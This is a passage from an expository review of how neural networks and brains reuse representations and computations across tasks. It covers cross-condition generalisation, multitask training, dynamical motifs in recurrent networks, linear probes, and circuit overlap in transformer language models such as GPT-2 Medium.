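| 0.5 | 0.89 | 100% | 100% | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 100% | red circle falls on the boundary | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 100% | 50% | 0.58 |

The last column gives the gap between the two classes for the "exactly one is 1" readout, which is c/√(2c² + 4). The readout tolerates more noise when the gap is wider. For comparison, the gap between red and blue is 1 at every value of *c*.

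More bending makes the difficult readout more reliable but eventually prevents transfer. Both work over an intermediate range. At c = 0.5, the colour decoder transfers in both directions, and the difficult readout works if the noise is small. Bernardi and colleagues found a surprisingly wide range of such compromises in simulations. They measured flexibility with shattering dimensionality, the average accuracy of ordinary linear decoders over every way of splitting the conditions into two equal groups.

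The example also shows why the two measures can give different results. At c = 2, transfer is perfect from circles to squares but fails from squares to circles. The parallelism score is a mediocre 0.45 and cannot capture this asymmetry, because a cosine is the same in both directions.

A representation can also have a perfect parallelism score and fail at cross-condition generalisation. Suppose two neurons place the blue and red circles at (0, 0) and (1, 0), and the blue and red squares at (2, 1) and (3, 1). These points form a parallelogram, so the representation factorises exactly and the parallelism score is 1. A decoder trained on circles again checks whether the first neuron exceeds ½, so it labels both squares red. A decoder trained on squares labels both circles blue. Cross-condition generalisation is therefore 50%, which is chance. Subtracting twice the second neuron's activity from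 the first's would give the correct colour in all four cases, but the second neuron is silent for every circle, so circles provide no information about how to weight it. Generalisation fails because the shape direction, (2, 1), is not orthogonal to the colour direction, (1, 0).

Bernardi and colleagues give two further reasons to be cautious about the parallelism score. If the test conditions lie much closer together than the training conditions, a decoder may put them on the same side of its boundary even though the directions are parallel. The score also uses only the mean activity in each condition, so it does not account for noise that spreads further in some directions than in others, which can tilt the decoder's boundary.

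### Monkeys, patients and language models

Bernardi and colleagues devised these tests for two monkeys that had learned whether to hold or release a button after each of four images. Correct responses to two of the images earned a reward. Every 50 to 70 trials, without warning, the correct response to every image reversed. After seeing one or more images following a switch, the monkeys did better than chance on the images they had not yet seen since it. They had apparently inferred that the context, meaning the whole set of rules, had changed.

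Context, reward value and action define eight conditions, which can be split into two equal groups in 35 ways. The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two areas of the prefrontal cortex. Just before an image appeared, ordinary decoders could read most of the 35 splits, but very few splits passed the cross-condition test. Context and value passed it in all three areas. After the image appeared, an ordinary decoder could read context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but cross-condition generalisation for context was at chance there.

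The geometry of the monkeys' neural representations resembled a bent square more than a flat one. Shattering dimensionality was at least 0.7 before the image appeared and about 0.88 after. Simulated representations that were perfectly factorised and matched the recordings' cross-condition generalisation always had lower shattering dimensionality than the recordings.

Bernardi and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small artificial network they trained to report whether handwritten digits from 1 to 8 were odd or even and whether they were greater than 4. In the network's last hidden layer, ordinary decoders could read all 35 splits of the digits almost perfectly, but only the two splits it had trained on passed the cross-condition test. The geometric measures therefore identified which variables the network had learned, which ordinary decoding could not have done.

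The held-out conditions tested generalisation only in the decoder, because the monkeys had met all eight conditions many times. Bernardi and colleagues assume that a decoder's generalisation is a good proxy for an animal's, but acknowledge that this may not always hold. They also point out that a large lookup table of trial sequences could support the same inferences without explicitly representing context.

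Courellis, Minxha and colleagues (2024), in *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference*, applied the approach to people. The team's own summary, *The shape of our thoughts*, describes recordings of more than 3,000 neurons in 17 epilepsy patients doing a similar task. The hippocampus represented context in an abstract format when patients successfully inferred the switches, but the team did not find this in the other five brain areas it monitored. Patients who were told the rules developed the same geometry as those who learned by trial and error. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, applied both measures to Llama and Qwen models doing a text version of the task, and found comparable geometry in the higher layers when the models inferred a switch. Similar scores do not mean that brains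 and language models reach the geometry in the same way or use it for the same purpose.

### Training on many tasks

The digit network had to report two variables, and those two became abstract. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, asked whether variables also become abstract when no task requires the network to report them directly. They described each stimulus by five continuous variables and used a separate network to scramble these into a representation of nearly 200 dimensions, with about 4% of units active at a time. A decoder trained on half the range of stimuli did badly on the other half.

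They then trained a feedforward network to undo the scrambling, though only indirectly. The network had to answer a number of yes-or-no questions, each of which divided the five-dimensional space of stimuli with a flat boundary at a random angle. A typical question therefore depended on all five variables at once. Johnston and Fusi examined the layer just before the output, using two tests:

- **Classifier generalisation.** A linear classifier learns a new question from half the space and has to answer it in the other half.
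- **Regression generalisation.** A linear regression has to predict a variable's exact value in the other half, which exposes much smaller distortions.

With one question, the layer's activity collapsed onto a line that held little information beyond the answer. With more questions than variables, the classifier and regression generalisation scores both approached their maximum. The classifier score passed 90% at eight questions, and the regression score passed an r² of 0.8 at nine. After ten questions, a classifier using the network's representation could learn a new question from almost as few examples as one using the five variables themselves.

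The explanation is that answers to many such questions are redundant. For a simplified network with linear outputs, the training loss for stimulus *x* is

L(x) = ½ Σᵢ [sign(Ax) − W r(x)]ᵢ²,

where the rows of *A* define the questions, r(x) is the layer's activity and *W* contains the output weights. The loss is smallest when r(x) is a linear function of the answers, sign(Ax). For P questions about D variables, most of the variation in the answers lies in roughly min(P, D) dimensions. Fifteen questions about five variables thus push the layer towards about five dimensions, which together carry the original variables.

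The result depends on the questions having that shared structure. Johnston and Fusi also created "grid questions" by dividing the space into a grid and assigning each cell to "yes" or "no" at random. The answer to one grid question is little help in predicting the answer to another, and networks trained only on these questions did not recover the five variables. But a network that learned 15 ordinary questions kept a strongly abstract representation even with more than 45 grid questions added. It probably combined a shared linear structure with a smaller nonlinear part for the grid questions, much like the bent square.

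The scrambled input already had to be linearly decodable. When inputs folded back on themselves so tightly that linear decoders struggled, regression generalisation stayed at chance. Networks also represented a variable abstractly only if their tasks required it.

As with the monkeys, most of these experiments tested only the decoder on unfamiliar stimuli, since the network had trained on the whole range. In some stricter tests with images, Johnston and Fusi withheld certain shapes or chairs from the network itself. They found fully abstract representations of position and size for the new shapes, but only partly abstract ones for the new chairs. In another experiment, they also trained the network to reconstruct its input image. They then extracted a vector for "larger" from two shapes, added it to the representation of a third, and got an image of the third shape, enlarged. This is closer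 to composition than a decoding test is, because the sum of two vectors produced a meaningful output.

Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, proved a related result for networks that receive noisy evidence over time. An ideal network answers each question with a probability, which depends on how far its best estimate of the stimulus lies from the question's boundary. If μ is that estimate, the boundary is at cᵢ · x = bᵢ, the noise has standard deviation σ, and *t* observations have arrived, then

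ŷᵢ = Φ(√t (cᵢ · μ − bᵢ)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and cᵢ has length 1. Each answer therefore gives a distance from a known boundary. With at least as many independent boundaries as variables, the distances fix μ, just as distances from enough walls fix a position in a room. Some noise is essential to the argument, because an ideal network without noise would answer with exactly 0 or 1 and the distances would disappear. The theorem guarantees linear decodability once there are as many tasks as variables, but orthogonality only when tasks greatly outnumber them.

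### One winner per group

None of this gives individual neurons a particular meaning. In *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning*, Gutheil, Hitzginger and Legenstein (2026) obtained specialised neurons by dividing the last hidden layer into groups and allowing only one neuron in each group to be active. The most strongly driven neuron output 1 and the others output 0.

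They proved that if such a network learns enough varied linear tasks perfectly, each group will represent exactly one variable, and each neuron one of its values. The proof assumes that the groups match the variables in number and size. Other codes would fail on some of the tasks. For example, if the variables are colour (red or not) and shape (square or not), one group could represent colour while the other represented whether exactly one of "red" and "square" is true. The two groups together would determine the shape, but only through a nonlinear calculation, so a linear output layer could not solve a task about shape.

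Training did not always find this solution. With five variables of five values each and 30 tasks, three of five runs solved the tasks perfectly, and all three had the predicted code. When the groups had more neurons than the variables had values, four of five runs succeeded, often with several neurons representing the same value. On images of coloured shapes, three of five runs trained with a penalty that encouraged sparse output weights recovered every shape, colour and position. The theory requires as many tasks as there are values in total, which is 25 in the first setup. In practice 20 could be enough, but no run with fewer than 20 solved its tasks perfectly.

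Classifiers using the resulting codes generalized well to new combinations. Gutheil and colleagues trained a new classifier without one pairing of values, then tested it on that pairing. With 100 examples of a new task, a classifier using the winner-take-all code scored 0.987, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier using the scrambled input scored 0.917 with 4,400 examples. The comparison does not isolate the bottleneck's contribution, since the winner-take-all code had been trained on 50 other tasks and the scrambled input had not. An ordinary layer trained on the same tasks might have done as well, because a linear decoder's performance depends on the code's geometry, whether or not that geometry lines up with individual neurons.

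### What a successful linear decoder proves

Much of the evidence for structure in large models is weaker than a cross-condition test. It comes from linear probes that read a variable accurately under the conditions they were trained on, which can happen even when the network has learned nothing. In a simulation in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026), a probe recovered two hidden variables almost perfectly from an untrained network with about 100 units. This is possible because a sufficiently wide layer with random weights computes so many different functions of its input that some weighted sum of them will approximate almost any smooth variable.

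They propose also running the prediction backwards, from the variables *z* to the activations f(x):

R²_rev = 1 − (variance of f(x) that a linear function of z leaves unexplained) / (total variance of f(x)).

The forward direction tests whether the variables can be decoded from the activations, and the reverse direction measures how much of the activations the variables account for. In the colour and shape example, a forward probe trained on all four objects is perfect at every value of *c*, while R²_rev falls from 1 at c = 0 to 0.80 at c = 2. In the simulation with 1,024 units, R²_rev was about 0.2 for random weights. It reached 0.78 in networks trained to output the variables, and 0.99 when training also penalised large weights, although forward probes were perfect in both cases. So even trained networks with the same probe accuracy can have different geometries.

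The researchers then tested DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels, on drawings of people and animals whose positions they controlled. Forward probes explained 88% of the variance in position, compared with 66% for an untrained copy of the model. In the reverse direction, position explained 18% of the variance in the trained model's representations and 2% in the untrained copy's. Training had a larger effect than the forward probes suggested, but position still accounted for a small part of what the model represented.

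Their third test is more relevant to reuse. They trained probes to predict position from drawings in one style and applied them to the same scenes in another, which is a form of cross-condition generalisation. With the change of style, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 in DINOv3, and from 0.51 to 0.23 in the untrained copy. The trained model's directions for position were therefore partly shared between styles.

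A representation can be reusable even if its reverse score is low. Suppose a thousand neurons that responded only to background texture were added. Colour and shape would then explain almost none of the total variance, but their square would be intact and a suitable decoder could still transfer. Something like this may explain why larger DINOv3 models had better forward probes but lower reverse scores. Kutluozen and colleagues accept that their variance-based measures undervalue variables with small or sparse signals. They also note that superposition can make a linear probe fail even when the underlying representation is linear. Probe accuracy is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a linear representation.

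Like any decoding result, transfer across conditions does not show that the network uses the direction the decoder found. Kutluozen and colleagues predict that when a representation fails their tests, intervening along a probe's direction will work under familiar conditions but less well on new combinations, though they have not yet checked this.

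## Do recurrent networks reuse the same dynamics across tasks?

The tests so far examine a network's activity at single moments. In a recurrent network, remembering an angle or reaching a decision depends on how activity changes over time. The network could encode an angle along the same directions in two tasks but maintain it differently in each. Researchers therefore also compare how activity changes over time in different tasks to test whether the network reuses a mechanism.

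### Fixed points, attractors and rotations

Many of the networks in these studies follow an equation of the form

τ dh/dt = −h + σ(W_rec h + W_in u + b),

where *h* is the activity vector, *u* is the input, σ is the activation function, *b* is a learned offset and τ sets the pace. W_rec holds the weights between neurons and W_in the weights from the inputs. As long as the input stays constant, the equation gives every point in activation space one direction and speed of movement, like the current in a river. A different input changes the current everywhere at once.

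A fixed point is a pattern of activity that stays the same from one step to the next. Near it, each simulation step multiplies a small displacement by a factor λ, which can differ between directions. After ten steps, a displacement of 1 shrinks to about 0.11 if λ = 0.8, stays at 1 if λ = 1, and grows to about 6.2 if λ = 1.2. If displacements shrink in every direction, the point is an attractor, and activity that starts nearby ends up there. If they grow in at least one direction, the point is unstable, and activity moves away along that direction. An unstable point between two attractors can act as a decision boundary, because the side on which activity starts determines which attractor it reaches.

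A network can use directions with λ = 1 to remember a continuous quantity. In a ring attractor, for example, the fixed points form a closed loop. Activity pushed off the loop returns to it, but activity on the loop stays where it is, so its position can store an angle.

The ring can also rotate within activation space. The network's outputs are weighted sums of its activity, so differences in activity at right angles to the output weights don't change the outputs. A ring that lies in those directions stores an angle without producing a response. If a change of input then turns the ring towards the output weights, the network responds with the stored angle. Rings, decision boundaries and rotations are dynamical motifs, patterns of activity over time that a network could use in more than one task.

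### Fifteen tasks in one network

In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) looked for shared motifs in networks that learned 15 tasks together. They adapted these tasks from the 20 that Yang's team had used.

| Group | Tasks | What the network has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed response | 2 | Wait for a signal, then point towards a visible stimulus (Pro) or away from it (Anti) |
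| Memory | 2 | The same, but the stimulus disappears before the response |
| Reaction | 2 | Point towards or away from a stimulus as soon as it appears |
| Decision-making | 5 | Compare two successive stimuli and point towards the stronger |
| Matching | 4 | Respond to a second stimulus only if it matches the first by a given rule |

The network received a fixation signal, two stimulus channels and a separate rule input for each task. The rule inputs were orthogonal, so they did not indicate which tasks were related.

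A network trained only on MemoryPro shows how the motifs work. Before the stimulus appears, activity sits at a fixed point in the centre of a ring. The stimulus pushes it outwards in a direction that depends on the angle. When the stimulus disappears, the inputs are the same as before it appeared, so the fixed points must be the same too. But activity now starts further out, so it settles on the ring instead of returning to the centre. When the fixation signal goes off, the ring turns towards the output weights and the network outputs a direction.

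To check whether the ring in the memory period and the ring in the response period were really one motif, Driscoll and colleagues blended the two inputs,

(1 − α)u_memory + αu_response,

with α rising from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and located the fixed points at each step. If the relevant fixed points move smoothly and keep their stability, the researchers count the motif as shared. A sudden jump or a change in stability (a bifurcation) counts against sharing, although a different path between the two inputs might have avoided it. In this network an approximate ring was present at every step.

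A network trained on both MemoryPro and MemoryAnti used one ring for both tasks. Position on the ring corresponded to the response direction, not the stimulus direction. The reversal had already happened during the stimulus period, when the rule input shifted an unstable fixed point and so sent activity towards a different attractor in each task. The network therefore reused its memory across the tasks, but it had no reversal step that could act on any angle held in memory.

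In the 15-task networks, Driscoll and colleagues measured how much each neuron's activity varied with the stimulus in each period of each task. Periods with similar demands involved similar groups of neurons. This pattern held across 48 combinations of design choices, with three networks for each, and was much weaker in untrained networks. It also appeared in tanh networks, but the groups did not align with individual neurons. When the researchers blended the rule inputs, they found that several tasks that required remembering an angle shared a ring attractor, while two tasks that required only a category shared a pair of point attractors.

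Sharing was selective. DelayAnti and ReactPro, which have little in common, occupied mostly separate subspaces during the stimulus, and the relevant fixed point jumped when the researchers blended the two tasks' rules. ReactAnti and the two tasks that involved matching exact angles each had a period unlike any in other tasks.

Other methods partly confirm this account. *Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator* (Hazelden, 2026) traced how small disturbances spread through a multitask network and also found structured reuse of known motifs. *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (2026) analysed another 15-task network, in which a ring attractor formed when the fixation signal was on. When the signal was off, a single fixed point replaced the ring, whereas in Driscoll and colleagues' MemoryPro network the ring lasted into the response.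 Separately trained networks may therefore store an angle in the same way but use different dynamics to report it.

### Lesions and new tasks

Like Yang's team, Driscoll and colleagues silenced clusters of neurons, but they also examined how this changed the fixed points. In a network of 128 neurons, silencing one cluster impaired only the tasks with a delayed response. In the two memory tasks, the fixed points for the stimulus period barely moved, but in the response period the ring of fixed points no longer turned towards the output weights. Silencing a cluster associated with reversal left the fixed points of MemoryPro nearly unchanged. The fixed points therefore showed which step failed, which researchers could not tell from a fall in accuracy alone. However, the clusters matched the motifs only loosely, because the boundaries between clusters were somewhat arbitrary. For two of the six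 lesions, the researchers silenced two neighbouring clusters together.

They also tested whether networks could reuse existing motifs to learn a new task. They trained networks on tasks other than MemoryAnti, froze the weights, and then trained the networks on MemoryAnti by adjusting only the weights from a new rule input. This adds one number per neuron, which acts as a constant input to that neuron. Networks pretrained on the other 14 tasks learned quickly. Networks pretrained only on DelayAnti and MemoryPro, which between them require reversal and memory, learned about as quickly. Networks pretrained on DelayPro and MemoryPro, which involve no reversal, learned much more slowly or failed, as did networks with no pretraining.

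Networks learned MemoryAnti quickly when the motifs already existed, and its fixed points then connected smoothly to those of the earlier tasks. This is better evidence of reuse than the ability to learn a task through one input vector, because a new input can also create new dynamics in a frozen network. Some networks without a reversal motif eventually learned MemoryAnti this way, developing a new fixed point for the stimulus period and keeping the old ring for memory.

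Driscoll and colleagues then held out each task in turn. Pretraining sped up early learning for nearly all of them. But on the two tasks that involved matching exact angles, which had motifs of their own, the pretrained networks never performed as well as networks trained in full on those tasks.

### Adding and subtracting rules

Yang and colleagues found that a network could sometimes perform a task without its own rule input. They instructed it by combining the inputs for three other tasks:

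delayed anti ≈ anti + (delayed go − go).

Here "go" means pointing towards the stimulus and "anti" means pointing away. The part in brackets isolates what the delay adds. The tasks form the corners of a parallelogram, as in the colour and shape example. Most of the 40 networks performed the delayed anti task well with this combination, but failed with the anti input alone or with anti plus delayed go. Their activity had a matching structure, with the change from go to delayed go nearly parallel to the change from anti to delayed anti. The arithmetic also worked for choosing the stronger stimulus on one channel after a delay, even though it required setting a rule input to −1, a value that never occurred in training.

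It failed for matching tasks. In principle, one could obtain "respond if the directions match" from

"respond if the categories match" + ("respond if the directions differ" − "respond if the categories differ"),

but the networks could not perform the task with this input. Driscoll and colleagues' results suggest a possible reason. In their networks the two category tasks shared motifs, while the two tasks that compared exact angles did not. Four tasks that don't form a parallelogram inside the network leave this kind of arithmetic with no fourth corner to find.

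Even the successes were not compositional generalisation, because the networks had already trained on delayed anti with its ordinary rule input. The combined input only had to activate existing dynamics. *Natural language instructions induce compositional generalization in networks of neurons* (Riveland and Pouget, 2024) tested the arithmetic on tasks that networks had never practised. It raised average accuracy from 39% to 60%, so the method carries over to new tasks, but much less reliably. Other researchers have tried similar arithmetic with vectors inside language models.

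### Instructions in English

In their main experiment, Riveland and Pouget replaced arbitrary rule inputs with written instructions. A pretrained language model converted each instruction into a vector, and a trained linear layer reduced that vector to 64 numbers for the recurrent network. They trained the network on 45 of 50 tasks, then gave it instructions for the other five. The table gives average accuracy on the first attempt.

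| Source of the task information | Accuracy on held-out tasks |
|---|---|
| Arbitrary code for each task | 39% |
| GPT-2 | 57% |
| Word counts only | 64% |
| GPT-2 XL | 68% |
| SBERT | 79% |
| SBERT, large version | 83% |
| Hand-coded description of the task's structure | 88% |

The 39% reflects behavior that suits every task, such as not responding while the fixation signal is on. SBERT's developers trained it to represent the meanings of whole sentences, and this training mattered more than size, since GPT-2 XL was the largest model in the comparison. When Riveland and Pouget swapped the instructions between held-out tasks, accuracy fell most in the networks that had done best, which indicates that these networks relied on the content of the instructions.

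A harder test held out four to six tasks from the same family. The two SBERT networks scored 71% and 72%, and the network with hand-coded descriptions also fell to 72%. Its descriptions still fully specified the structure of the new tasks, so misunderstood instructions cannot explain that drop. More likely, the recurrent network had been trained on too few of the relevant steps.

Networks also tended to perform better on held-out tasks when their representations had the geometry described in the previous section. One held-out task required choosing the weaker stimulus on the first channel. The large SBERT network placed this task near the missing corner of a parallelogram and scored 82%, while the GPT-2 XL network had no consistent direction separating "weaker" from "stronger" and scored 6%. Across models and held-out tasks, cross-condition generalisation correlated with accuracy at r = 0.61.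 That leaves more than 60% of the variance unexplained, and a better language model could have improved both measures independently.

The task vectors did not transfer well between networks. Riveland and Pouget decoded written instructions from one network's activity and gave them to a second network, which scored 93%. When they instead copied the first network's 64-number vector directly into the second, the second network scored 31%, even though both networks had the same design and had learned the same tasks.

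### Moving an arm

All these tasks end with the network indicating a direction, which suits an analysis based on fixed points. Driscoll and colleagues acknowledge that this analysis may not capture tasks with complex movements or constantly changing inputs. In *Multitasking Recurrent Networks Utilize Compositional Strategies for Control of Movement*, Lazzari and Saxena trained a network to control a simulated arm with muscles, using visual feedback and feedback about the arm's position. The network learned ten types of movement at various speeds and in various directions.

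The network reused motifs across movements with similar paths and produced compound movements by joining a motif for extending the arm to one for retracting it. Different movements shared a low-dimensional region of activation space, while successive stages of a movement occupied orthogonal subspaces. With its recurrent weights unchanged, the network could learn held-out movements through new input weights, and it could also produce target movements from combinations of existing rule inputs. Reuse therefore also occurs in tasks that don't consist mainly of holding something in memory.

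### Building the parts in

The networks of Driscoll and colleagues developed their motifs while practising many tasks together. Shan, Sun and Duncker (2025), in *Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse*, designed a model with explicit parts. A "what" system infers which stage of a task is under way, such as stimulus or response. A "how" system, which is a recurrent network, has a set of weights for each stage and blends them according to that inference:

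W_rec(t) = Σ_z p_t(z) U_z V_zᵀ.

Here p_t(z) is the probability that stage *z* is under way at time *t*, and U_z V_zᵀ is a weight matrix that acts through only a few dimensions. The input and output weights change in the same way.

Shan and colleagues trained the model on three tasks, one after another. In two of them, it pointed towards or away from a stimulus that had just disappeared, with no memory period. The third was MemoryPro. They then froze the recurrent network and let only the "what" system learn MemoryAnti, whose stages had all appeared in the earlier tasks, but not in that sequence. The model reached about 83% accuracy within 40 trials. Three baselines, pretrained on the same tasks and free to adjust all their weights, reached only 53% to 64% after 512 trials.

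The model had a large advantage because its designers built in the assumption that tasks consist of recurring stages. The result shows how valuable explicit reuse can be when that assumption holds, but it isn't evidence that ordinary training produces reusable parts. The "what" system identifies stages only from the inputs and correct responses, which are the same during fixation and memory, so it merged the two into one stage.

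Costacurta, Bhandarkar and colleagues (2024), in *Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation*, imposed less structure. They used a small network to adjust the strength of different components of a larger network's weights, without specifying what each component was for. After training on three tasks, they froze the larger network and retrained only the small one on MemoryAnti. This design learned the task more consistently than a comparison network with retrained input weights, even though the latter had more weights to adjust. But when Shan and colleagues trained the same design on tasks one at a time, it quickly forgot the earlier ones, so having reusable components was evidently not enough to protect them from later training.

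### Shared subspaces in monkeys

Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (*Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, 2025) looked for reuse in two monkeys that switched between three tasks. The monkeys saw a coloured shape and moved their eyes to one of four targets.

| Task | What the monkey judged | Where it responded |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Shape | Upper left or lower right |
| C2 | Colour | Upper right or lower left |
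| C1 | Colour | Upper left or lower right |

C1 combines the judgement from C2 with the responses from S1. In the lateral prefrontal cortex, a colour decoder trained during C2 also worked during C1, and one trained during C1 worked during C2. The two tasks require different eye movements, so the decoder could not have relied only on the movement. Colour transfer was weaker and later in three other areas and absent in the striatum. Response decoders transferred between S1 and C1 in all five areas.

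The recordings also suggest how the brain combines these parts. During C1, the strength of the colour signal in the shared subspace predicted the later response signal on the same trial, but only for the pair of targets that C1 used. The monkeys received no cue about the current task and had to infer it from rewards. When C1 returned and the last task to use its targets had been S1, the accuracy of the shared colour decoder rose from 64% to 69% between the 40th and 110th trials, while shape decoding fell from 53% to 49%, which is about chance. The brain apparently strengthened the colour representation and suppressed the shape representation as the monkeys identified the task.

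This is evidence of reuse, but it does not show generalisation to a new combination, because the monkeys had practised all three tasks for months. Tafazoli and colleagues also compared subspaces, not fixed points, and did not disrupt the shared activity to test whether behaviour depended on it.

Sharing is not universal in the brain either. Awan, Mushiake and Matsuzaka (2023), in *Non-overlapping sets of neurons encode behavioral response determinants across different tasks*, compared two versions of an arm-reaching task and found that largely separate neurons in the monkey posterior medial prefrontal cortex encoded them. Rotating the activity space could not reconcile this with a shared subspace, because a decoder that relies on one group of neurons receives no task signal when a task uses another. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* found that, within a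 single task, greater overlap between memory subspaces in the medial prefrontal cortex was associated with better performance, but there was no such relationship in the posterior parietal cortex.

### Tasks designed from shared parts

Researchers built most of these tasks from shared steps, so reuse may reflect the task set more than the networks. Driscoll and colleagues suspect that the tasks' modular structure caused the motifs, and think gradient descent may also have contributed.

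A network could have learned a separate solution for every task, so the task set does not make reuse inevitable. Driscoll and colleagues still found shared motifs in noise-free networks nearly ten times as large, so a shortage of neurons does not explain the sharing either. Vafidis and colleagues suggest that networks share structure because training on several tasks stops them from fitting their representations too closely to any one task. In their networks, this produced a shared sheet of stable states that stored two variables.

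Networks also seem to share less across tasks that have less in common. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes 20 networks trained on five kinds of choice. Four kinds used largely overlapping subspaces. The fifth, which required memory because it presented the options one after another, used a nearly orthogonal subspace. We can therefore infer little from success on these task sets about how well networks would find common steps in less orderly problems.

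Networks also don't necessarily divide tasks into the parts their designers had in mind. Shan and colleagues treat the responses in MemoryPro and MemoryAnti as two different stages, because the correct response relates differently to the stimulus in each. The networks of Driscoll and colleagues reversed the angle earlier and then used the same response motif for both tasks.

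## Do language models reuse the same components across tasks?

The recurrent networks in the last section were trained on tasks that researchers had built from shared steps. A pretrained language model learns from ordinary text, so nobody knows in advance which tasks share a step or which components carry it out. Researchers therefore find a circuit for each task separately and check how much the circuits overlap. Overlap is easy to find because a model needs some of its components for almost everything it does, so overlap alone doesn't show that two tasks share a computation.

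### Finding a circuit by attribution patching

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component. That is slow even in a small model such as Qwen3-4B, which has 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks and about 350,000 MLP neurons. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used it as follows:

1. Pair a clean prompt, such as "Compute: 47 + 63 =", with a corrupted prompt that has different numbers and therefore a different answer.
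2. Run the model on both prompts and save the output a_c of every component *c*.
3. Let L be the log-probability of the correct answer to the clean prompt. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient of L with respect to every component's output.
4. Score each component by multiplying the change in its output by that gradient:

score(c) = (a_c(corrupted) − a_c(clean)) · ∂L/∂a_c.

5. Keep the highest-scoring components, for example the top 10%, as the circuit for that prompt.

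The score estimates how much L would change if the component's corrupted output replaced its clean output. The estimate assumes that L changes linearly with the output, so it fails where the model's response levels off. Suppose L rises one-for-one with a component's output until the output reaches 0.5, then stays flat. If the clean output is 1 and the corrupted output is 0, patching would lower L by 0.5. But the gradient at 1 is zero, so the component scores zero.

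Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over several points between the corrupted input and the clean one. With five points, at outputs of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the gradient is 1 at three and 0 at two, so the estimated drop is 0.6, close to the true value. A second method, relevance patching (RelP), uses a single backward pass but changes how the gradient is computed, for instance by treating the attention pattern as fixed.

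Researchers usually compare two circuits by computing the Jaccard index, the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 30 components each that share 20 have an index of 20/40, or 0.5. Two random sets that each contain a tenth of a model's components would have an index of about 0.05.

### Names and colours in GPT-2 Medium

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) made the first strong case for reuse. They compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 attention heads. In the names task, which is the kind Kadu and colleagues used, the model might read that Matthew and Robert enjoyed themselves at school, and then have to complete "Robert gave a ring to" with "Matthew". In the colours task, the model sees one worked example, then reads about three objects, such as a blue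 pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to give the colour of one of them.

They used path patching, a slower method that actually replaces activations. Changing one head can affect the answer directly or through later heads. The experimenter isolates the direct effect by patching the head while holding later heads at their original values. The experimenter first finds the heads with the largest direct effects on the answer, then the heads that most affect those, and so on backwards through the model.

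In the names task, some heads detect that "Robert" occurs twice. Inhibition heads pass on a signal to ignore the repeated name, and mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. Another head, a negative mover, attends to the repeated name (gives it a large weight in determining what it copies) and makes that name less likely as the answer. In the colours task, many of the same heads detect that "pencil" occurs twice, and many of the same mover heads copy the answer. Between these steps, content-gatherer heads replace the inhibition heads and pass on which object the question is about.

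Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 were in both, a Jaccard index of 0.78. Other tasks shared much less with these two. A task about choosing a later year shared three or four of its 18 components with them, and a task about capital cities shared four of its 16, and all four were mover heads. These fractions are out of one circuit's components, whereas the Jaccard index divides by the components in either circuit, so the Jaccard indices for these tasks would be even lower than the fractions.

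GPT-2 Medium always named one of the three colour options, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours. When Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover to attend only to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes.

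Some of this improvement was almost guaranteed, because the experimenters had to know which colours were wrong. The negative mover head lowers the probability of whatever it attends to, and redirecting that head alone raised accuracy to 78.1%. Redirecting only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, a more informative result because these heads work mainly through other heads. The mover heads then paid less attention to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer, as expected from the names circuit. The link between inhibition and mover heads therefore works for colours as well as names, although the model uses it poorly without the intervention.

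Comparing lists of heads can also miss a shared function. In the larger GPT-2 XL, the ten most important heads for the names task and the ten for the colours task did not overlap. But Merullo and colleagues found that five of the names-task heads, four movers and a negative mover, behaved the same way in both tasks. A model with more heads can have several that do the same job, and two tasks may rely on different ones.

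### Six tasks in five models

Merullo and colleagues chose the colours task because it seemed to need a strategy similar to the one for the names task. Li and Subramani compared six tasks, several of which have little in common: two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the names task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and easy and hard science questions from the ARC benchmark. They used five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

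For each task, they found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples, keeping the top 10% of units each time. The task circuit S consists of the units that appear in at least half of these. They did this once with whole components as the units and once with individual MLP neurons, then tested each circuit on 200 further examples using three measures:

- **Reuse** is the average share of an example's circuit Cᵢ that belongs to the task circuit, |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|. It measures recurrence across examples of one task, not reuse across tasks.
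- **Necessity** compares ablating S with ablating a random set of the same size and make-up. It is (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without S) / normal accuracy.
- **The specificity gap** is the drop in accuracy on a task when one ablates its own circuit, minus the average drop on that task when one ablates each of the other five circuits.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
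|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Necessity (mean) | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap (mean, points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

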